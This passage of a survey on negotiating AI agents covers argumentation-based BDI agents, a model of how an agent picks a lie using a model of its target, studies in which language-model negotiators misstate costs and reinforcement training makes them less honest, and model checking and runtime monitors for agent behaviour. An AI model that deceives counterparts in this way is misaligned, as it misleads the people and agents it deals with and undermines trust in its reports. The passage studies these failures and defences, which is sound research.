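2. B replies with a rebuttal. It intends to hang its mirror, this requires the nail, and it would no longer have the nail if it gave it away.
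3. A knows that a mirror can also hang from a screw. It offers B the screw and screwdriver, which it doesn't need, and explains the method.
4. B adds the method to its beliefs. The nail is no longer essential to its plan, so its objection fails and it hands the nail over.

Both agents can now do what they wanted. Parsons and colleagues derived this exchange by hand and left implementation to future work, so it shows what the logic permits, not how well such agents perform.

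The last step depends on a rule called "Trust", under which an agent adopts any belief that another agent reports to it. A's explanation happened to be true. If A had made it up, and screws could not hold mirrors, B would still have given away its nail. The agents also accept any proposal they can't argue against, which makes an ignorant agent easy to persuade because it has few beliefs to base an objection on.

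### Threats, promises and appeals

*Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) does not assume that agents tell the truth. Its agents are also classical BDI agents, but a message changes an agent's beliefs only after the agent has evaluated and accepted it.

In the paper's opening example, a robot on Mars asks another robot to dig for a mineral, and the other refuses. The first robot can threaten to break the other's antenna, or promise to help move its equipment tomorrow. The second robot then has to judge whether the first would follow through, and how much it needs its own antenna.

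According to Parsons and colleagues, an earlier version of this work identified five types of argument. A steel merchant could use them all:

- **Threat:** it will sell the stock to someone else.
- **Promise of a reward:** the shop will get priority on its next order.
- **Appeal to precedent:** the shop paid €940 a tonne last year.
- **Appeal to prevailing practice:** other customers accept delivery in three weeks.
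- **Appeal to self-interest:** a larger order would save the shop money.

The persuader chooses among these using its model of the counterpart. It needs an estimate of how important each of the other side's goals is, because a threat works only if it endangers something the other side values. It can correct the model by watching how the other side reacts. Over repeated encounters, agents can learn whose threats and promises are credible. Kraus and colleagues implemented the theory in the Automated Negotiation Agent and demonstrated it in a simulated world of blocks.

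The shop's agent can check last year's price in the shop's own records, but it has no similar way to check whether another buyer exists or what other customers accept. A merchant's model of its counterpart can also help it find persuasive false arguments as well as true ones.

### Choosing a misleading message

In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built a classical BDI agent that uses its model of another agent's mind to choose a misleading message. They define deception as intending to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. In their example, a car dealer agent, Donald, wants to sell a car that it believes is unsafe. A buyer agent, Ivan, believes that a safe car is worth buying and asks whether this one is safe.

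1. Donald imagines saying that the car is unsafe. It predicts that Ivan would not buy it.
2. Donald imagines saying that the car is safe. It predicts that Ivan would believe this and decide to buy, which is what Donald wants.
3. Donald estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers: Ivan's trust in it, its own skill at communicating, and its confidence in its model of Ivan. If each is 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.
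4. Donald compares the estimate with a threshold. A reckless deceiver goes ahead at 0.25 or more, and a cautious one at 0.75 or more. Below its threshold, it tells the truth.

In the example, Donald lies because it is reckless; a cautious Donald would have told the truth. Ivan is a sceptic that believes only sources it trusts at 0.75 or more. It trusts Donald at 0.8, so it believes the lie and decides to buy the car. To reach 0.75, the three numbers would each have to be about 0.91.

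Sarkadi and colleagues set three conditions for an exchange of this kind. First, the target must know that it lacks some piece of information, which is why it asks. They consider this condition weak, because a deceiver could also volunteer a claim. Second, the target must not already have a view on the conclusion the deceiver wants it to reach. Third, the deceiver must have a model of the target's mind, because without one it could cause a false belief only by accident.

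The model requires that the target have no prior view, which fits a car buyer better than a negotiator. The shop's agent already has some estimate of the merchant's lowest price, and the merchant only needs to shift it. Sarkadi and colleagues don't explain how an agent would obtain the three numbers. They tested the model by working through its possible outcomes, not in negotiations or on people.

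A counterpart needs a model of its target to plant a false belief, so a classical BDI agent's readable rules are a risk to its principal. A merchant that obtained the rules of the shop's agent could predict exactly which claims would make the agent pay more. Language-model agents have no such rules to steal, but a merchant that knows which model the shop uses can test its messages on another copy.

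### Lying, bullshit and deception

Sarkadi and colleagues wrote their agents in Jason, where recording a statement as false is different from having no record of it. This lets a programmer distinguish three forms of dishonesty.

| Form | What the speaker believes | What the merchant might say |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The statement is false | "Another customer wants this steel", when it knows that nobody does |
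| Bullshit | It doesn't know whether the statement is true | The same words, when it hasn't checked |
| Deception | The conclusion it wants the listener to draw is false | "Another customer asked about this steel today", when that customer has already bought elsewhere |

"Bullshit" is a technical term in this literature. A bullshitter may not care whether the listener believes a particular statement, as long as the speaker seems knowledgeable. A deceiver may lie, as Donald does, but Sarkadi and colleagues point out that it may also achieve its aim by telling the truth. A buyer that checks only whether statements are true would catch the merchant's lie but not its true statement that was meant to mislead.

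Panisson and others built an earlier Jason agent that could lie, bullshit and deceive. According to Sarkadi and colleagues, it assumed complete certainty and did not simulate its target's reasoning to find the best message.

These definitions are harder to apply to a language-model agent, which has no belief base to compare with its messages. Researchers can instead compare the messages with the facts in its instructions, or with the reasoning it writes before replying.

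### The cost of suspicion

An agent can defend itself against false claims by trusting them less, but the result depends on what it does with the claims it distrusts. Ivan believes the opposite of a distrusted claim, which gives four possible outcomes when the car is unsafe.

| | Ivan trusts Donald | Ivan distrusts Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Donald lies | Ivan thinks the car is safe | Ivan thinks the car is unsafe |
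| Donald tells the truth | Ivan thinks the car is unsafe | Ivan thinks the car is safe |

Sarkadi and colleagues call the bottom right-hand case "unintended deception". Suppose Ivan's trust in Donald is only 0.4. Donald, now cautious, estimates its chance of deceiving Ivan at 0.26 and admits the car is unsafe. Ivan assumes this is a lie and buys the car.

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. That is true of Ivan's rule, but Bayes' rule avoids the problem because it accounts for the fact that an unreliable source is sometimes right. As an original example, suppose the shop's agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the merchant has another buyer. The merchant would certainly mention a real buyer, but it sometimes invents one.

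| How often the merchant invents a buyer when it has none | Probability of a real buyer after the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.42 |
| Always | 0.30 |

If the merchant always claims to have another buyer, the claim carries no information and the agent should ignore it. The claim would be evidence that there is no other buyer only if the merchant made it more often when it was false than when it was true.

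Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, showed how this kind of suspicion can develop between agents that only try to maximise their own rewards. In their simulation, a buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer has to buy one of the two. The agents have explicit probabilities about each other, as a classical BDI agent with a Bayesian counterpart model does, though they are not BDI programs or language models.

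The simplest buyer picks the better fruit after allowing for the walk, and the simplest seller assumes that choice shows the buyer's true preference. A more sophisticated buyer realises that its choice will affect the price. Suppose it values the apple at 6 points and the orange at 4, and the walk to either takes away 5. Taking the apple gains it 1 point and taking the orange loses it 1. Pretending to prefer the orange therefore leaves the buyer 2 points worse off at first, but is worthwhile if it lowers the later price of the apple by more than 2.

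A more sophisticated seller expects this pretence. It still uses Bayes' rule, but with the probabilities that a buyer trying to mislead it would make each choice. In the earlier steel example, a buyer that thought a conceding merchant would fake toughness 60 per cent of the time would raise its probability that the merchant was tough from 0.50 to only 0.54 after a small concession, instead of to 0.78. Alon and colleagues found that sophisticated buyers made their choices less informative about their preferences, and that suspicious sellers reinterpreted or ignored those choices, although neither side had been programmed to deceive or distrust.

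This competition may never end. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulated societies of deceivers and investigators, in which strategies spread or died out. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle. A principal can't know in advance how deeply a counterpart will reason, so it can't make its agent safe by choosing a fixed depth.

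The principal also can't just choose the deepest reasoning available. *Between prudence and paranoia* describes simulations of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. When depths of reasoning were well matched, agents could deceive successfully and be reasonably sceptical. But agents whose reasoning was too sophisticated for the situation became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

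Refusing to believe a counterpart does harm in ordinary negotiations too. If agent B had dismissed A's explanation as a trick, it would have kept its nail and A could not have hung its picture. A shop's agent that ignores everything the merchant says would not learn that a lorry is free.

### Honesty and credulity in language-model agents

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured how often language-model agents mislead each other and how readily they believe what they are told. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and made simultaneous price offers over several rounds. Depending on the negotiation, both, one or neither knew the other's reservation value. Each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, played both sides of 320 negotiations.

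Another language model, GPT-5.2, then scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Average honesty ranged from 1.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for the two GPT models and Qwen3.5-9B. Agents that didn't know the other side's reservation value were generally slightly more trusting than neutral. In one negotiation, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

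When scoring honesty, GPT-5.2 judged that the agents seldom lied outright and more often made misleading claims or withheld information that would have helped the other side. A principal would usually want its agent to withhold its reservation value. A second judge, GLM 5.2, recorded outright lies more often, though the two judges ranked the experiments in almost the same order. The only human check covered twenty negotiations, and one of the researchers scored them.

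This dishonesty brought the agents little benefit. The less informed side got the better price, although standard theory predicts the opposite. In 66 to 71 per cent of negotiations, uninformed agents opened by asking for more than the other side could accept, compared with 5 to 7 per cent when both sides had full information. Informed agents knew that a deal was possible and conceded too much to get it. The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had the same trouble using what they knew.

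When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages and let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only offers, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half. The informed seller therefore did better without its misleading messages. The uninformed seller's advantage barely changed.

Training made the agents better at winning and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They based the reward on the model's financial gain and gave none for deception.

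| Role trained | Movement in price towards the trained side | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 45% of the range between the two reservation values | −0.35 |
| Seller | 35% or 47%, depending on the training method | Down by as much as 0.72 |

With one training method, sellers became so effective that the average price exceeded the most their untrained buyers could pay without a loss. In a separate test, removing the messages eliminated nearly all of a trained buyer's price advantage, so that advantage came mainly from what the buyer wrote. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers, but without messages their agreement rate in one condition fell from 63 per cent to 2.5 per cent, which suggests that the messages had helped to get those offers accepted.

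Training did not make buyers more suspicious. When neither side knew the other's reservation value, trained buyers became slightly more credulous, by 0.11 points across about ten training runs. A company that trains a purchasing agent only on its profits could therefore get one that misleads suppliers but is no better at noticing when they mislead it. The evidence comes from a single small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may respond differently.

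### A false claim that cost both sides a deal

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten newer language models in trading, bargaining and auctions while varying what each agent knew about the others. In one bargaining game, the seller's cost was 22.4 and the buyer valued the item at 26.6, so any price in between would have suited both. Neither knew the other's figure.

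The buyer, running on GPT-5.1, offered 23.3 and then 25. The seller, running on Claude Sonnet 5, replied that both offers were below its cost. In its private reasoning, it had calculated that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6, but it decided to hold out for a higher price. The buyer then reasoned privately that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. It raised its offer to 26, which it said was the most it could pay. The seller claimed that this too was below its cost and refused, giving up a profit of 3.6.

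The false claim entered the buyer's reasoning, but Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show that the claim changed the buyer's offer or that the seller meant to deceive. The buyer was on its last offer and might have gone to 26 anyway. The seller's refusal is also hard to explain as strategy, because no further offers were possible and 26 was clearly better for the seller than no deal.

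Other agents successfully challenged misleading claims. In a trading game, one GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. Its counterpart, which could see both sides' values, objected and got a more even deal. In another game, a Gemini agent rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed and got the best one available.

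An agent can accept a bad deal without being deceived. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 8 of 90 bargaining games when it knew only its own reservation value, and in 5 of 90 when it also knew that a profitable price existed. A software safeguard blocked all 13 attempts. In 11 of them, the model had written in its reasoning that it should refuse. One buyer valued the item at 41.4, calculated that paying 55 would lose it 13.6, concluded that it should reject the offer, and tried to accept it anyway. Correcting false beliefs would not have prevented this, because the buyer acted against a correct belief.

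If both sides could see each other's reservation values, neither could lie about them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure too. They scored each bargaining game by how evenly the agents divided the gains. With *c* as the seller's cost, *v* as the buyer's value and *p* as the price, the score is

4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

An even split scores 1 and an impasse scores 0. If the shop can pay up to €960 for steel and the merchant can accept as little as €880, a price of €920 scores 1 and €950 scores 0.44. The following averages are for games of up to six messages.

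| Model | Both know only that a profitable price exists | Both know both reservation values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Seven of the ten models did better with full disclosure, and the other three did worse. Disclosure raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80 to 100 per cent, but whichever agent opened used what it knew to take most of the gains. Sellers got 98.7 per cent of the gains when they opened and 17.4 per cent when they didn't. In auctions, full disclosure led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 agents obtained 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the participants ranked, and 64.1 per cent when they knew everyone's exact figures.

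Exact information was more useful when there was more to discover. In trades involving ten resources, it increased the total gains for nine of the ten models. A shop might therefore gain from saying whether it cares more about delivery or price, but revealing that it would pay €960 is a large risk. A neutral party could confirm that some acceptable price exists without revealing either side's limit.

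### What an agent can check

Alon, Barnby and colleagues point out that a deceiver has to create a false belief and also hide its real intentions. An agent that can't read its counterpart's mind can still make those intentions harder to hide.

**Facts outside the conversation.** The shop's agent can ask a rival merchant for a quote, look up last year's invoice, or request a certificate for the steel. It can't check the merchant's lowest price this way, because only the merchant knows it. If a claim is about the future, the agent can ask to have it written into the contract. A merchant that promises delivery in two weeks but refuses any penalty for lateness gives the agent reason to doubt the promise. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built similar protections into simulated markets of GPT-5.1 agents, varying whether customers could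 verify a service, whether sellers were liable for it, and whether sellers had reputations.

A merchant's past claims help the agent estimate how often that merchant invents another buyer. The agent can then judge whether a new claim should raise the probability that the buyer exists to 0.81 or leave it near 0.30. Because Jason labels beliefs with their sources, a programmer can have the agent review everything it accepted from a merchant it has caught lying. In a language-model agent, the false claim usually stays in the conversation, where it can keep influencing later replies. A good record is limited evidence of honesty, because a merchant can tell the truth about many small orders and then lie about one large contract.

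**Consistency with earlier offers.** If the merchant insists that it can't go below €920 and then offers €910, the agent knows that the first statement was false or that something has changed. It can ask which, and give less weight to the next "final" price. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) develops a related defence for an agent whose counterpart reasons more deeply than it does. A detector of this kind looks for behaviour the agent doesn't expect, so the agent may notice that something is wrong even if it can't work out the trick. But a careful liar stays consistent, like the seller whose cost was 22.4 and who claimed in turn that it was above 23.3, 25 and 26.

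Checks take time, so an agent should start with the claims that could do the most damage. If the shop's agent falsely believes the merchant can't go below €950, the shop may pay €70 a tonne too much but still does better than buying elsewhere at €960. If the agent falsely believes all the other merchants are out of steel, it may think even €1,000 is a good price. And if it falsely believes the steel is strong enough for the job, the shop could lose more than it paid.

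## What can be proved about a BDI negotiator before use?

Before a negotiation, a program called a model checker can examine every situation a classical BDI agent could reach and prove, for instance, that the agent never decides to accept a price it believes is over its limit. Researchers have proved similar properties for small auctions. Such a proof shows that the agent's choices fit its beliefs, but not that the beliefs are true. Nobody has a comparable proof for language-model agents, so researchers check the agents' actions and messages as they work.

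### Searching every state

A state is a snapshot of the agent and its surroundings, including what the agent believes and intends. Suppose the steel merchant may quote €940, €950 or €970 a tonne, the shop may set its agent's limit at €960 or €940, and the agent may be waiting, intending to accept, or finished. That allows at most 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 states. A model checker starts from the first state and follows every possible next event until it finds no new states. If a required property fails anywhere, the checker reports the sequence of events that led there.

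In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) compare model checking with testing and theorem proving. Testing is fast, but a hundred test negotiations might not include one in which the shop lowers the limit just after the agent decides to accept. Theorem proving covers every case, but it usually needs an expert to guide it. Model checking covers every case automatically, but it takes a great deal of computing time.

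The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's program inside a special version of the software that executes Java programs. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, AJPF follows one path and later returns to try the others. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already examined. AJPF can check agents written in several BDI languages, including Gwendolen, a small language designed for this purpose.

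### A property about beliefs

The properties that AJPF checks combine ordinary logic with five statements about agents:

- **B(*a*, *f*)**: agent *a* believes *f*.
- **G(*a*, *f*)**: *a* has the goal *f*.
- **I(*a*, *f*)**: *a* has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it.
- **A(*a*, *f*)**: the last action to change the environment was *f*, by *a*.
- **P(*f*)**: *f* is true in the environment.

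Two further symbols deal with time. □ means "in every state from now on", and ◇ means "in some state, sooner or later". A useful property for the steel buyer is

□(I(buyer, accept_950) → B(buyer, within_limit_950))

In words, whenever the buyer intends to accept €950, it believes that €950 is within its limit. AJPF does not allow variables in these properties, so the designer needs one for each possible price.

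A buyer whose plan for accepting requires a price within the limit might seem certain to pass, but it can fail like this:

1. The merchant quotes €950.
2. The buyer believes its limit is €960 and forms the intention to accept.
3. The shop lowers the limit to €940, and the buyer records this.
4. The buyer still intends to accept €950, which it now believes is too much.

This is the fault described earlier, in which an AgentSpeak agent checks a plan's condition only when it selects the plan. A tester could easily miss it, but a model checker would find it and print the four steps. The programmer could then add code that drops the intention when the limit changes and run the check again.

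The notation can't express some beliefs that matter in bargaining. It can't represent one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs, so a designer can't use it to check how the buyer reasons about whether the merchant thinks the shop is desperate. It also has no operator for probability. The designer could have the agent store "the merchant is probably tough" as a plain statement, but the property would then cover only that statement, not the calculation behind it.

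### Model-checking an auction

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) introduced a way to model-check classical BDI agents in *Model Checking AgentSpeak* and tried it on a simulated auction. Because a model checker needs a finite number of states, they defined a restricted version of AgentSpeak with fixed limits, such as a maximum number of beliefs an agent can hold. They then translated the agents into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker.

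*Model Checking Multi-Agent Programs with CASP*, from the same year, describes an auction with three agents and ten rounds. The first agent always bids 6. The second bids 4, and the third bids 3. If the third agent has won nothing after a set number of rounds, it proposes an alliance to the second, which then bids 0 while the third bids 7 for them both. Bordini and colleagues verified three properties, among others:

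- If the third agent wants the alliance and doesn't believe it has won, it comes to intend the alliance.
- The second and third agents both come to believe that they are allied.
- Once they both believe this, the third agent goes on to win.

They gave no running time for the auction, though they noted that SPIN handled larger problems better than a Java-based alternative. The check of the third property does not show that the alliance would beat a rival that responds, because the first agent keeps bidding 6 even after it starts losing to bids of 7.

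*Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust* (Webster, Dennis and Fisher, 2009) applies the AJPF model checker to a series of auctions between agents written in Gwendolen. In the simplest, each bidder makes one bid and an auctioneer announces the winner. In the others, one bidder pools its money with another. It may plan this from the start or try it only after losing, and in two versions it approaches only bidders it trusts. Every property checked held, and the paper reports how long the checks took.

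| Auction | Property | Agents, including auctioneer | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The highest bidder eventually believes it has won | 3 | 44 | 55 seconds |
| Simple | Same | 4 | 265 | 7 minutes |
| Simple | Same | 5 | 1,706 | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Coalition planned from the start | The bidder that forms it eventually believes it has won | 5 | 4,571 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| Up to two coalitions, formed after losing | The bidder that forms the winning one eventually believes it has won | 5 | 6,728 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
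| Up to two coalitions, formed after losing | A losing bidder eventually adopts the goal of forming one | 5 | 2,780 | 58 minutes |
| Coalition with a trusted bidder | The bidder that forms it eventually believes it has won | 5 | 2,065 | 26 minutes |
| Same, but trust can change | Same | 5 | 2,065 | 21 minutes |

The last auction is the closest to a real negotiation. The four bids are 100, 200, 25 and 150, and the first bidder loses to the second. The first bidder trusts the other two. If it approaches the one who bid 150, they win together with 250. If it approaches the one who bid 25 first, their combined bid of 125 loses, so it stops trusting that partner and tries the other. Webster and colleagues used AJPF to confirm that it ends up winning either way, running the check on an ordinary desktop computer with 2 GB of memory.

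These results are narrower than the properties suggest. In the simple auction, the auctioneer's program announces that whoever bid 200 has won, without comparing the bids. The check therefore holds for the example's bids of 100, 150 and 200, but would fail if the highest bid were 190. The bidder stops trusting a partner for having too little money, so "trust" here has nothing to do with honesty. All the agents in the simple auction believe whatever they are told, and none of them lies. Webster and colleagues presented the auctions as small examples of a method that could later handle larger systems, and the auctions are good evidence for that modest claim.

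### A sound choice from a false belief

Suppose AJPF has proved the steel buyer's property for every price, and the buyer then accepts €950 a tonne. The proof guarantees that it believed €950 was within its limit of €960. The shop could still lose money in several ways:

- The quote left out a delivery charge of €25 a tonne, so the steel really costs €975.
- A rival merchant now sells the same steel for €930.
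- This merchant would have accepted €885, so the shop pays €2,600 too much on forty tonnes.

In all three cases the property holds in every state, because it concerns only the relation between the agent's intention and its belief. In the first case, the agent's belief about the limit is false. In the other two, that belief is true, but the agent is wrong about the market or the merchant.

The counterpart can even create the belief that the proof relies on. Webster and colleagues' bidders have a rule that adds anything another agent tells them to their beliefs. If the steel buyer had the same rule, the merchant could send the message "€970 is within your limit". The buyer would believe it, intend to accept €970 and still satisfy the proved property. A designer can prevent this by letting only the shop change beliefs about the limit, and can then check that no sequence of messages from the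 merchant gets around that rule. But the designer has to think of this second property, because nothing in the first shows that it is needed.

Model checking can sometimes expose a false belief. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues tested two simulated cleaning robots, one that collected rubbish and one that burned it. They expected that whenever the first robot believed there was rubbish where it stood, there would eventually be rubbish at the incinerator. The property failed because the second robot could burn the last piece while the first was still beside it and had not yet updated its beliefs.

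The checker could find this outdated belief because the simulated world contained the true location of every piece of rubbish. A designer could likewise simulate a merchant with a definite reservation value and check whether the buyer's estimate of it is always right. If that value can be anything from €860 to €920, this property will fail however good the program is, because an accepted offer doesn't reveal how much less the merchant would have taken.

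### What the proof takes for granted

In the simple auction, each extra bidder multiplied the number of states by about six. The checking time grew faster, increasing 9.5 times between four agents and five. At that rate, six agents would take about ten hours on the same computer and seven would take about four days. Faster computers and better software help, but each added agent uses up much of the improvement.

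Uncertainty also slows verification. When the cleaning robots' rubbish could be anywhere on a grid of 25 squares, the Java-based checker took nearly 19 hours to verify one property, and SPIN took 66 seconds. With the rubbish in fixed places, the times fell to 77 seconds and 5 seconds. A designer who fixes the merchant's behaviour in advance will likewise get a quick proof, but it will cover only a merchant that behaves that way.

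Real offers make this worse. With whole-euro prices from €880 to €1,000, delivery in 1 to 30 days and orders of 1 to 40 tonnes, there are 145,200 possible offers and about 4 × 10⁵¹ sequences of ten offers. A designer can shrink the problem by replacing each price with "within the limit" or "over the limit", since the buyer's property depends only on that. The proof would then not rule out mistakes in the code that sorts prices into those two groups.

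A property requiring that an agent "eventually" accept a good offer sets no deadline, so the agent satisfies it even by accepting a week after the offer expired. AJPF also generally checks properties only at the end of each reasoning cycle, so it can miss a fault that appears and disappears within one. It can check only a single program on a single machine. If the merchant withdraws an offer while the buyer's acceptance is on its way, AJPF will check that case only if the designer has included message delays in the simulated environment.

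The checker has to examine the agent's surroundings too, so somebody must write a program that simulates the merchant, the market and the network. If that program never sends an ambiguous quote, the proof does not show what the agent would do with one. Markets are usually open systems, in which any number of different agents may interact, and Bordini and colleagues doubted whether their methods could deal with such systems satisfactorily.

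*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) criticises the early AgentSpeak method because it verifies an abstract version of a system instead of the real implementation. AJPF avoids much of this problem by executing the agent's own program. But it still relies on an interpreter, the software that runs programs written in the agent language, and Dennis and colleagues did not prove their interpreters correct.

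A proof applies only to the version of the program that was checked. If the buyer agent later learns a new rule for conceding, somebody has to repeat the check. A neural network inside the agent is harder still to check, because nobody can write out all its possible responses as a short list of states. Agiollo and Omicini survey BDI agents with learned parts of this kind.

One way around the difficulty is to keep the learned part from making the final decision. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting a generative model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine which ones the agent adopts, keeps or revises. A designer could then replace the language model with a stand-in that may suggest anything, and check that the rules never allow a price over the limit. This would work for a hybrid agent such as Cui and Lin's teacher, which passes its probabilities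 to an explicit planner. The check would show that bad suggestions can't make the agent exceed the limit, but not that the suggestions are good.

### Why bother with a proof?

The buyer's property can be stated because a classical BDI agent's beliefs are explicit. A checker can look up whether the buyer believes €950 is within its limit. A language-model agent has no equally reliable record of its beliefs, since it may act against what it has just written, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games. A classical agent could not do this if a corresponding property had been proved and the proof's assumptions held.

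Dennis and colleagues argue that a check should cover why an agent acts as well as what it does. A buyer might refuse €970 because it believes the price is over the limit, or because it failed to read the message. The refusal is the same in both cases, but a buyer that failed to read the message would also refuse €900. Checking a property that mentions beliefs can distinguish the two cases.

Some guarantees also don't require an accurate model of the counterpart. If the simulated merchant can send any message at any time, a proof that the buyer never accepts more than €960 holds whether the merchant is honest, lying or running faulty software. The proof covers only the kinds of message included in the model. When a single contract could ruin the shop, ruling out the worst outcomes matters more than a good average score in tests.

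*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the agent before it is in use, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests that engineers could translate the properties into ordinary language, which would help people without mathematical training check that the engineers have proved the right things. The shop's owner can't read □ and → but might well notice in a translation that none of the properties mentions delivery charges.

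A small agent is easier to check than a large one, so it may make sense to verify only the part that has to be safe. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), a BDI agent forms part of a robot's safety system, and AJPF checks that agent against formal safety requirements. A company could similarly verify a simple agent that approves or blocks a more capable agent's offers.

Proof is still not enough by itself. The shop also needs to test its agent against many simulated merchants to learn how often it misjudges them. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) develops a way of running BDI agents in simulations. Tests can also measure how much these misjudgments cost, but only for the merchants that somebody thought to simulate. Neither proof nor testing shows what is happening in the agent's current negotiation.

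### Watching the agent at work

Run-time verification uses a monitor to check a system's current run against a formal rule as the system operates, rather than checking every possible run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as a lightweight complement to model checking that is particularly useful for "black-box" systems, whose internal workings are hidden. It therefore suits language-model agents as well as classical ones.

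*RV4JaCa* (2022) applies the idea to classical BDI agents on JaCaMo, a platform built partly on Jason. One component reads every message between the agents and passes it to a monitor, which checks it against a formal property. If the monitor finds a violation, the system can add a belief to a special agent, which can then intervene. For the steel buyer, the monitor could check that no acceptance exceeds €960. It couldn't check the buyer's original property from messages alone, because the merchant and the buyer don't send each other their private beliefs. The monitor must also act before an acceptance goes out, because afterwards it is too late to stop the agent from agreeing to a bad contract.

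*Agents as Software* (2026) describes a customer-service agent built on a language model. The agent looks up an order, checks the returns policy and then tries to issue a refund. A monitor keeps a list of established facts and unmet obligations. The refund rule requires that the customer's goods have arrived, but their status is recorded as "not shipped", so the monitor blocks the refund. The agent then makes a new plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

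A rule like this could require the steel buyer to get a rival quote on the same day before it accepts any offer. Because the agent has to collect evidence first, the rule deals with whether its beliefs are true more directly than the proof about its intentions did. The monitor still depends on its records, so if the warehouse marks the wrong parcel as received, the refund goes through.

Different rules need different kinds of monitor, so *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) presents an interface that lets several monitors watch the same language-model agent and combines their decisions. The interface does not verify the model's reasoning. The paper also notes that a task the agent delegates may continue outside the local system. If the shop's agent hires another agent to talk to the merchant, a monitor on the first may not see what the second agrees to.

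### Checking the rules of a negotiation

A framework from August 2026 applies run-time checks to bargaining between language-model agents. Such agents can exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in 2025, and use outside tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that these protocols carry messages but don't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient, or even better for each side than no deal.

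Formal rules exist for alternating offers and for sealed-bid auctions. In the bargaining version, turn numbers must go up by one, the two sides' shares of an issue can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody can move the deadline. A program between the agents rejects messages that break a firm rule, flags suspicious ones and records everything. It checks individual messages rather than every possible negotiation, so it needs much less computation than model checking but proves much less.

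One rule is poorly suited to ordinary bargaining. It requires an agent to give a reason if it twice in a row makes an offer that is worse for itself than its previous one. Albayaydh and Zhao included the rule to catch confused agents, but it would also require a reason each time a buyer made ordinary concessions, such as raising its offer from €900 to €910 and then to €920.

The test of the framework used two issues, A and B, of 100 units each. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of the issue it valued more produces 400 points in total, while splitting both issues equally produces 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Two small models, each playing both sides, had 30 negotiations in each condition. The table shows the average share of the maximum in negotiations that ended in a deal.

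| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal, though over 90 per cent already did in free conversation. The checks added little to the average value. Albayaydh and Zhao put more weight on consistency, because the standard deviation of the results fell with both models. It fell substantially for Llama 3.1, from 0.152 to 0.083, but only from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout, which could easily be chance with 30 negotiations. Llama 3.1 also did barely better than an equal split in every condition, so its messages could follow all the rules while it still missed most of the gains from trade.

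Proving that a strategy is best under an auction's rules does not show that an agent will use it. In one set of auctions, three bidders valued an item at different amounts, such as 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. Economists have proved that bidding one's true value is always a best strategy under this rule. When Llama 4 Scout had the highest value, 90, it bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The bidder with the highest value won every time, so the results alone would not have revealed the difference. But a bidder that offers 100 for something worth 90 to it will lose money if a rival bids 95.

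The framework therefore verifies that messages have the right form and are in the right order. None of its bargaining rules compares an offer with the agent's reservation value, so a loss-making deal in the correct format would pass. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that it can't detect manipulation in ordinary language. For example, a merchant can falsely claim to have another buyer without breaking any rule about turn numbers.

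## How have agents done when they closed deals alone?

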